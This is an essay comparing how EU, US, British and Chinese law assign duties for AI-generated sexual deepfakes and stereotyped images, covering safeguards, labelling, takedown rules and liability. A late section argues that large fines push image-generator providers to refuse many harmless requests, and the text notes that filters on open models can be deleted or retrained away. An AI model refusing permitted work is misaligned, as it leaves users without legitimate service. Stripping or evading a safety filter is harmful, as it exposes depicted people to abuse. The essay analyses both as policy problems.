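The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, but the definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It therefore covers a travel agency that makes an advertisement with ChatGPT, but not a man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour for his own amusement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) translates the two terms as developers and users, which is adequate for companies but not for private individuals.

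Providers must mark generated images in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that they are artificial. The rule, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), requires the marks to be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible" and exempts standard editing. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market.

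Deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since 2 August 2026. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Obvious art and satire need only a discreet notice. If the travel agency published a realistic fake picture of a real beach, the provider would have to add the hidden mark and the agency would have to tell the public that it was fake. The man with the fake nude would not have to disclose anything.

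### What the EU ban requires of a general-purpose generator

The scandal over Grok's images led the EU to go beyond requiring labels. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December, according to the regulation and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), although The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) gives the date as Tuesday 1 December.

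An app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs is now illegal in the EU unless it has their consent. For a general-purpose image generator, a regulator would have to answer three questions:

1. Could the provider reasonably foresee that the system would make such images?
2. Can people make them repeatedly without significantly modifying the system?
3. Does the system lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent these images and to correct misuse once someone notices it?

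If the answer to all three is yes, the provider may not offer the system in the EU. It may still build a model that can draw nudes. The regulation's list of possible safeguards includes cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned images, including when people try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways.

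The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. In OpenAI's September test, between 0.5% and 1% of the sexual prompts still produced an unsafe picture with Images 2.5. Whether that is good enough depends partly on other companies' results, so the standard will rise as filters improve. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results to show a regulator. Testing for child abuse images may break the law, so the regulation allows for it where national law provides a defence.

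Many of the pictures that prompted the EU ban may fall outside it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted people in underwear and swimwear among Grok's sexualised images, but for adults the ban excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. This exclusion keeps clothing shops' virtual try-on tools legal, and a ban on every unwanted bikini picture would be hard to enforce. A woman whose picture Grok had altered to show her in a bikini would therefore need to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy or the right to one's own image.

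Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material, so a business user who gets a nude by accident does not break it. Private individuals aren't deployers, so the ban as worded doesn't seem to cover them, and national criminal law has to deal with them instead. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and then publishing such fakes where this is likely to cause serious harm.

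The ban gives the depicted person more control than OpenAI's opt-out list does. A provider whose system is meant for sexual images of real people must have a reliable way to get and prove their consent. This is close to Calabresi and Melamed's property rule, because the person must consent before the image is made.

Jarovsky explains that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of this money goes to the victim, who has to seek compensation under national law. Fines from the EU's AI Office go into the EU budget. The AI Office supervises companies that build a generator on their own general-purpose model, and generators inside very large platforms, while national authorities supervise most of the rest. According to The Brussels Times, 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no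 proper framework for enforcing the ban. That gap probably matters more for small undressing apps than for OpenAI or xAI.

### The Take It Down Act

American federal law applies mainly after someone publishes a picture. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. This includes "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from an authentic picture. If the fake shows an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the publisher meant to harm that person or did so, that the person hadn't voluntarily exposed in public what the fake shows, and that it isn't a matter of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime, and courts must order offenders to pay restitution.

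The criminal provisions took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Since 19 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The duty began four months too late to help the women in Grok's January pictures, and it wouldn't have helped those shown in swimwear, because the federal definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual content.

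A person who makes a fake nude and keeps it private doesn't break the Act, and neither does the company whose software generated it. Providers have no duty under the Act to filter prompts, mark pictures or keep records. The removal duty applies to services that mainly host users' content, or that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. An image generator that returns pictures only to the person who asked for them probably fits neither description.

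Grok's public account on X is harder to classify because the crime requires someone to *knowingly* publish a picture, and a company whose software posts automatically may not know what it has posted. The user who asked for a public reply fits that definition better. X still has to remove the picture on request.

Removal is also slower than generation. Platforms must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, but a user can make a slightly different fake in under a minute, and the victim would have to find and report that one too.

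### State laws and pending bills in Congress

Some states have passed laws that apply to the suppliers of tools. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, makes a company liable for supplying software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. It does not cover general-purpose generators, because they have many other uses. California's AB 621, in force since 1 January 2026, lets victims sue people who knowingly or recklessly help the makers of sexual deepfakes. It also puts pressure on web hosts and payment firms that keep serving a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what it does.

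Neither law resembles the EU's rule for general-purpose generators with weak safeguards, but Congress might eventually go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) introduced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would set safety rules for the most advanced AI models and civil penalties for companies that break them. The discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

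The developer's liability would depend largely on the word "unintended". If a model returned a sexual picture of a real woman in response to a harmless request, nobody would have intended it, and the developer might have to pay. If a user asked for that picture, the developer could argue that the model had done what someone intended. The victim could answer that the developer never intended it, and the final text would need to settle whose intent counts. A law written for the most advanced systems might also not cover a small image model.

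Other proposals deal with liability more directly:

- Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties bring claims against AI developers.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI, including claims for defective design and failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.
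- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

The AI LEAD Act would bar the enforcement of contract clauses that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This could threaten terms that now shift responsibility to users, such as the $100 liability caps of some image generators. If a developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer might be held liable in its place and then have to try to recover the money from it.

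### Britain and China

The law in England and Wales holds users responsible for creating fake intimate images as well as for sharing them. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including a fake one, has been a specific offence since 31 January 2024. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. This applies even if the user keeps the image private, which the US Take It Down Act wouldn't cover.

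The British government's measures against the tools targeted suppliers. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material. In early 2026 ministers said they would also use the bill to outlaw undressing tools. Both measures depend on what a tool is designed to do, so unlike the EU's ban, they don't obviously cover a general-purpose generator with poor filters.

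China gives providers the broadest duties. Rules in force since 10 January 2023 require providers of face-editing tools to prompt users to notify anyone whose face they edit and get that person's separate consent. Since 15 August 2023, providers of public generative AI services have been responsible for output as producers of online content. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity and sex, when they choose training data and design their systems. The same rules require content to reflect "core socialist values", so providers must also censor political content.

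China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, divide duties among providers, platforms and users. Providers must add a hidden label to the file and, where the content might mislead people, a visible one. Platforms must check for these labels and warn viewers, and users must declare generated content when they publish it. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duties and then keep a record for at least six months, which leaves evidence of who took responsibility.

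| Stage | European Union | United States | England and Wales | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider, if safety requires cleaner data | Nobody under the Take It Down Act | Supplier of a tool designed for child abuse images, under the 2025 bill | Provider must act against discrimination |
| Generation | Provider must have safeguards and mark pictures; deployer must not seek banned images | Nobody under the Take It Down Act; suppliers of some tools under state law | User who creates or requests a fake intimate image | Provider must label pictures and answer for content |
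| Publication | Deployer must disclose deepfakes | User who publishes an intimate image | User who shares an intimate image | User must declare generated content; platform must check |
| Removal | Platform, once it knows of illegal content | Platform, within 48 hours of a valid request | Platform, under the Online Safety Act | Platform and provider |

### A sexual deepfake under these laws

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to a hosted generator, gets a realistic nude and posts it on a social network. In England, he has committed a crime before he posts it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes posting it a federal crime and lets his colleague have it removed within 48 hours. If he emails it to the office instead, no platform has to remove it, because the Act's removal duty excludes email.

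In the EU, whether a provider has broken the law depends on its safeguards. One harmful picture that gets past them doesn't prove a breach, because the result has to be reproducible, but a prompt that produces such a picture nearly every time would be strong evidence. The provider might then owe a large fine without the woman harmed by the picture receiving any of it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive might help a woman harmed by a fake image of herself. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim without proving that its manufacturer was careless, and injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health. The woman could claim from the image generator's provider if the fake caused her a diagnosable depression and a court found the generator defective because its safeguards were so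 poor. The provider can't reduce its liability because someone else's act contributed to the harm, so blaming the user would be a weak defence. She couldn't claim under the directive for distress that falls short of a medical condition, or for the invasion of privacy alone.

### Whether a stereotyped advertisement gives anyone a claim

Only China's rules require providers to act during training against stereotypes like the one in the travel agency's advertisement, which showed local people as grinning servants. The EU lets providers process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, but its legislators added that this "does not create any obligation" to look for it. The AI Act does require bias checks for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, but the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 or later. An image generator isn't high-risk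 just because it produces stereotyped images.

The agency may have to disclose that the picture is artificial, but the servants would still be in it. Platforms do not have to remove the advertisement unless it breaks another law.

Discrimination law offers a claim in a few settings. The US Fair Housing Act forbids housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference, whether in words or pictures. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), Black New Yorkers and a fair-housing group complained that for 20 years the newspaper had run housing advertisements whose models were almost all white, and that the few Black models often appeared as building staff or entertainers. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead. If the agency had used similar pictures to let flats, it could face the same sort of claim. US employment law also prohibits job advertisements that indicate a preference for one race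 or sex.

Ragin and the other plaintiffs sued the newspaper that published the pictures. The Fair Housing Act also covers anyone who makes such an advertisement or causes someone to make it, so a plaintiff might try to sue the provider of an image generator. It is an open question whether generating the picture would count as either. These housing and employment rules do not cover an advertisement for a beach holiday, and the EU's directive on sex discrimination in goods and services expressly excludes the content of advertising.

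Advertising rules cover more stereotypes but offer weaker remedies. Since June 2019 the British advertising code has prohibited gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence, and its general rules on offence also cover race. Anyone can complain to the Advertising Standards Authority, which can tell the agency to withdraw the picture. The complainant gets no compensation, and the provider is not involved in the case. Laws against misleading advertising are less useful, because a picture can demean a resort's staff without misleading customers about the holiday.

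Product liability law fits these harms worst. Under the EU's new directive, discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves, so neither the local people nor the agency that lost bookings could claim under it. American product liability law usually requires physical injury or damage to property.

A stereotyped picture can therefore give someone a legal claim, but usually only when it appears in an advertisement for something like a home or a job, and almost always against the advertiser. Women have no claim against anyone when thousands of unrelated pictures of chief executives leave them out. This is reasonable for a single picture, because courts would struggle to decide which pictures were too stereotyped, but it also gives the developer little legal reason to fix its model's defaults.

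### The costs of putting duties on providers

Large fines can push providers to refuse too much. Suppose a company has a turnover of €1 billion and earns two cents from each picture. The maximum fine under the EU ban would be €70 million, so cutting the risk of that fine by one percentage point would be worth €700,000. The company could refuse 35 million harmless requests before it lost that much revenue. Real fines may be far below the maximum, and users may cancel their subscriptions after too many refusals, but the incentive still favours refusing.

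The EU reduces this problem by defining the banned images narrowly and requiring only reasonable safeguards. The Take It Down Act does less to prevent it. The Act protects platforms from any claim over lawful pictures they remove in good faith, but platforms that leave up unlawful pictures risk action by the FTC. A removal request needs only a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture and a brief statement of good-faith belief. Someone could abuse this process to suppress an embarrassing but lawful photograph, and the 48-hour deadline gives a small website little time to investigate.

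The EU caps fines for small developers at the lower of the two limits, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000 for breaking the ban. But good safeguards don't cost less for a smaller company. If testing and filtering cost €200,000 a year, they would take 10% of the start-up's turnover and 0.02% of a €1 billion company's. Free safety tools such as Ethical-Lens could narrow the gap. Requiring start-ups to prevent their generators from undressing people in photographs is still justified, since their victims suffer as much as anyone else's, but the heavier burden on start-ups is a good reason not to add duties for minor harms.

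The EU ban is hardest to apply to open models. Under the regulation, a developer's duty to correct misuse should take account of how it released the system, including as open source. The regulation doesn't specify whether deleting a safety filter counts as a "significant technical modification". If deleting a few lines of code doesn't count, a developer can't rely on a removable filter and will have to remove sexual images from the training data before release. That would be a stronger safeguard, though people could still retrain the model. Hobbyists who share such retrained models for free may fall outside the ban, because the Act regulates supply in the course of a commercial activity.

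The AI Act also binds companies abroad if they place their systems on the EU market, as Cooley explains. But it is hard to collect a fine from an anonymous undressing site with no European office or bank account, and no regulator can recall a model that people have already downloaded. California's pressure on hosts and payment firms can help against such a site if the site depends on companies within California's reach. With a downloaded model, authorities can only pursue the user, and England's creation offence applies to him wherever the model came from. The police still have to learn that the picture exists, which may not happen until he shows it to someone.
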